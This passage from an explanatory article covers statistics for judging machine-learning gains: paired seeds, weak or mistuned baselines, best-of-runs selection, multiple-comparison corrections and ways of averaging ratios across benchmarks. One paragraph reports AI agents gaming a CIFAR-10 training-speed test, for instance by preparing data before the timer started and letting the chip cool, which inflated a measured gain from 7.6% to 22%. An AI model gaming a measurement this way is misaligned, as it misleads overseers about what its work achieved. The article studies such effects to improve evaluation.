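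The results table is therefore enough to support a reduction of at least 5%. Even if a reader mistook the standard deviations for standard errors, the widest interval would be 1.6% to 17.0%.

The correlation of 0.87 is calculated from a figure in the paper's appendix, where the gap between Muon and AdamW is 26 times the standard error of the paired difference. The gap is 6.6, so that standard error is about 0.25. Its square, 0.064, equals the sum of the two variances, 0.297, minus twice the covariance. The covariance is therefore 0.116, and dividing it by the product of the two standard errors gives 0.87. Because the published figures are rounded, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.97, but this uncertainty changes the confidence limits by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

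Shared seeds do not always help this much. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) lists the scores of two reinforcement-learning methods on three shared seeds, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of −0.69. The new method gained 3.15 points, with a margin of ±1.5 from the paired scores, compared with ±1.2 if the scores are treated as independent. A reader with only the standard deviations could safely have used the upper bound of ±1.6, which assumes a correlation of −1.

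The interval for Muon describes only the variation between seeds, because Bolatov and colleagues tested every model on the same 640 sentences. They also trained for 3% of the usual number of steps, so they call the ranking on this task provisional. The percentage also depends on the scale, because perplexity is an exponential function of the loss. The 9.7% reduction in perplexity is only a 2.4% reduction in loss.

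Some of the paper's smaller gaps do not pass the same check. Bolatov and colleagues count a difference as real if it is more than two standard errors from zero. With only three pairs of runs, the measured difference between two equally good optimizers would exceed that limit 18% of the time. The limit would have to be 4.30 standard errors to lower that rate to 5%. Muon's advantage on a set of small molecules is 2.4 standard errors, which gives a *p*-value of 0.14. Bolatov and colleagues themselves call this result marginal.

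### Errors that no interval covers

If a comparison is unfair, repeating the experiment gives the same unfair result, and more runs only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

A common cause is a poorly tuned baseline. Papers on new optimizers often claim a speedup of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, meaning that AdamW needs 1.4 to 2 times as much training to reach the same loss. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) tested these claims by tuning AdamW and ten alternatives equally carefully. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

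They also tested an AdamW recipe that several earlier papers had used as their baseline. Changing only its learning rate made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore be reported as twice as fast as AdamW without being any better than a properly tuned version. Using identical settings for both optimizers doesn't solve the problem, because the best settings differ. For example, the best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for the Lion optimizer.

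Poor tuning can also put the new method at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings for their largest models from smaller ones. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) used different rules to adjust the settings for model size and found that Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. If the settings caused this disagreement, running more seeds would not resolve it.

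Even with good tuning, the gain can be large, small or negative depending on which baseline the researchers choose. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (Apte, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) introduced an optimizer that does not require the length of training to be set in advance. It needed 11–52% fewer steps than the leading optimizer of this kind, and usually did about as well as tuned AdamW or better. But an optimizer that did use a preset training length reached a loss about 0.03 lower, a difference several times the standard deviation between seeds.

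Weak baselines are common in other areas too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a re-examination of seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved reasoning. The papers gave the original models scores well below those reported elsewhere. Another review found weak baselines in 60 of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. A reader can check a baseline by looking up its score in other publications. If the baseline in the running example scored 43% elsewhere under the same conditions, the gain would be 7% instead of 15%.

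A method can also exploit how researchers measure success. In a 2026 test, AI agents tried to reduce the time it takes to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Claude Fable 5's measured improvement was 22%, but its best solution without the exploits was only 7.6% faster, at 1.83 seconds instead of 1.98. The exploits included preparing data before the clock started, searching for unusually fast machines, and letting the chip cool before the timed part. Repeating the measurement would not have revealed these exploits, so someone had to read the code and decide which changes counted as faster training.

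Test contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions during training, has a similar effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) investigated why even random or wrong rewards seemed to improve the Qwen2.5 models at mathematics. These gains appeared on well-known tests but seldom with other models, such as Llama. On a new set of problems that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. As with overfitting, resampling the questions can't detect contamination. In the running example, 60 memorized answers could produce the whole gain.

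The choice of baseline prompt can change a measured gain. To measure how much step-by-step reasoning helps, researchers often compare it with a prompt that asks only for the final answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) found that many models reason anyway. On a mathematics test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did so in 41% of its answers, while the largest Mistral model never did. This raises some models' baselines more than others and shrinks their measured gains unevenly. When the paper used a baseline that prevented written reasoning, which model gained more changed in about one in five pairs.

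The relative gain also depends on the scoring rule. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mainly taught a model to put its answers in the required format. Under a lenient rule that ignored the format, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after much longer training, and the paper describes this improvement in reasoning as much smaller than the formatting effect. Similarly, if only the new model can run code or search the web, the relative gain includes the benefit of those tools.

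### Selecting the best result

The best of several noisy scores is usually higher than the method's true average. With normally distributed scores, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.3 points in the running example. If the researchers compared their best new run with the average baseline run, they would typically report a gain of 21% instead of 15%. The same comparison between two identical methods would show a gain of 6%.

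Reporting only the first run avoids this bias, but the result then depends on the luck of a single run. *Phantom Gains* (2026) studied models that learn from their own answers. One method changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three seeds. The first run alone suggests an improvement, but the average change is 0.1 points, with a margin of error of almost 9 points.

Trying many methods causes the same bias. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 new methods on the same questions, with five runs each, and all of them have the same true score as the baseline, 40%. The highest-scoring method will still appear about 1.7 points better than the baseline on average, a relative gain of 4%. Publishing only the most favourable benchmarks has a similar effect.

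The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 20 methods, each comparison gets an error rate of 0.25% instead of 5%. If the new method in the running example were the best of 20, the critical value would rise from 2.14 to about 3.64, and the interval for its gain would widen to between 1.5% and 31%. The correction adjusts only the interval, so the 15% estimate would still tend to be too high.

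Bolatov and colleagues made six comparisons with AdamW on each of four tasks and did not correct for the number of comparisons. With three seeds, a gap must exceed 10.9 standard errors to be significant after correcting for six comparisons, and 21.9 after correcting for all 24. Muon's gap on LM1B is 26 standard errors, so it is significant under either correction.

Such a strict correction can also discard real improvements. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested rules that AI agents could use to decide whether to adopt a modified version of themselves. One rule was to adopt whichever version scored best on a benchmark that the agents used repeatedly. In three of the 30 runs, agents using this rule adopted 35 versions, six of which were not real improvements. With a Bonferroni-style rule, agents adopted only two versions in those three runs, both real improvements. Over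 all 30 runs, the average true improvement was 7.0 points with the first rule and 2.4 with the second. The paper's own method also averaged 7.0 points, with no false improvements in the same three runs.

A simpler solution for a single claim is to select the best method first, then retrain it and the baseline with new seeds and test both on new questions. The ordinary interval applies to the new scores because they were not used to select the method.

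### Averaging gains over several benchmarks

In the foreword to the computer performance textbook *Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos* (Molero, Juiz and Rodeño, 2004), Ramon Puigjaner warns that someone acting in bad faith can use common methods of comparison to prove a claim and its opposite. Averages of ratios make this easy. Suppose an old model scores 20% on one benchmark and 80% on another, and a new model scores 40% on both.

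| Summary | New model divided by old | Old model divided by new |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 | (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | √(2 × 0.5) = 1 | √(0.5 × 2) = 1 |
| Ratio of the totals | 80/100 = 0.8 | 100/80 = 1.25 |

Each model is 25% better than the other by the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean and the ratio of the totals avoid this contradiction, but they measure different things. The geometric mean gives equal weight to equal proportional changes, so doubling one score cancels out halving another. The ratio of the totals compares the average scores, so it reflects how many correct answers each model gives if all benchmarks count equally.

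A single benchmark with a baseline near zero can dominate both kinds of average ratio. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately for each of five tests. They report accuracies and do not average relative gains, but averaging the gains from their results would show this effect.

| Test | Score before training | Score after training | Score ratio |
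|---|---|---|---|
| Use of software tools | 52.57% | 67.01% | 1.27 |
| Chemistry | 30.18% | 68.84% | 2.28 |
| Physics and materials | 38.51% | 62.64% | 1.63 |
| Biology | 70.84% | 85.94% | 1.21 |
| Recent news | 0.25% | 45.75% | 183 |

The news questions are about events after the original model's training data ends, so that model got only one of 400 right. The next table gives the average gain with and without this test. The last column shows the result if the original model had answered one more news question correctly.

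| Summary of the relative gain | Without news | All five tests | One more correct news answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60% | 3,688% | 1,858% |
| Geometric mean | 55% | 302% | 250% |
| Ratio of the totals | 48% | 72% | 71% |

One lucky guess would halve the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is less sensitive but would still change by 52 percentage points, while the ratio of the totals would hardly change. If the original model had got no news questions right, only the ratio of the totals could be calculated.

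The ratio of the totals is therefore the safest single figure when all benchmarks use the same scale, and Fieller's method applies to it directly. Different kinds of measurement, such as accuracy and running time, can't be meaningfully added, so summarizing them together requires the geometric mean of the ratios. Its interval comes from averaging the logarithms of the ratios, but every baseline must be clearly above zero. In either case, a table of the separate scores shows readers whether one benchmark produced most of the gain.
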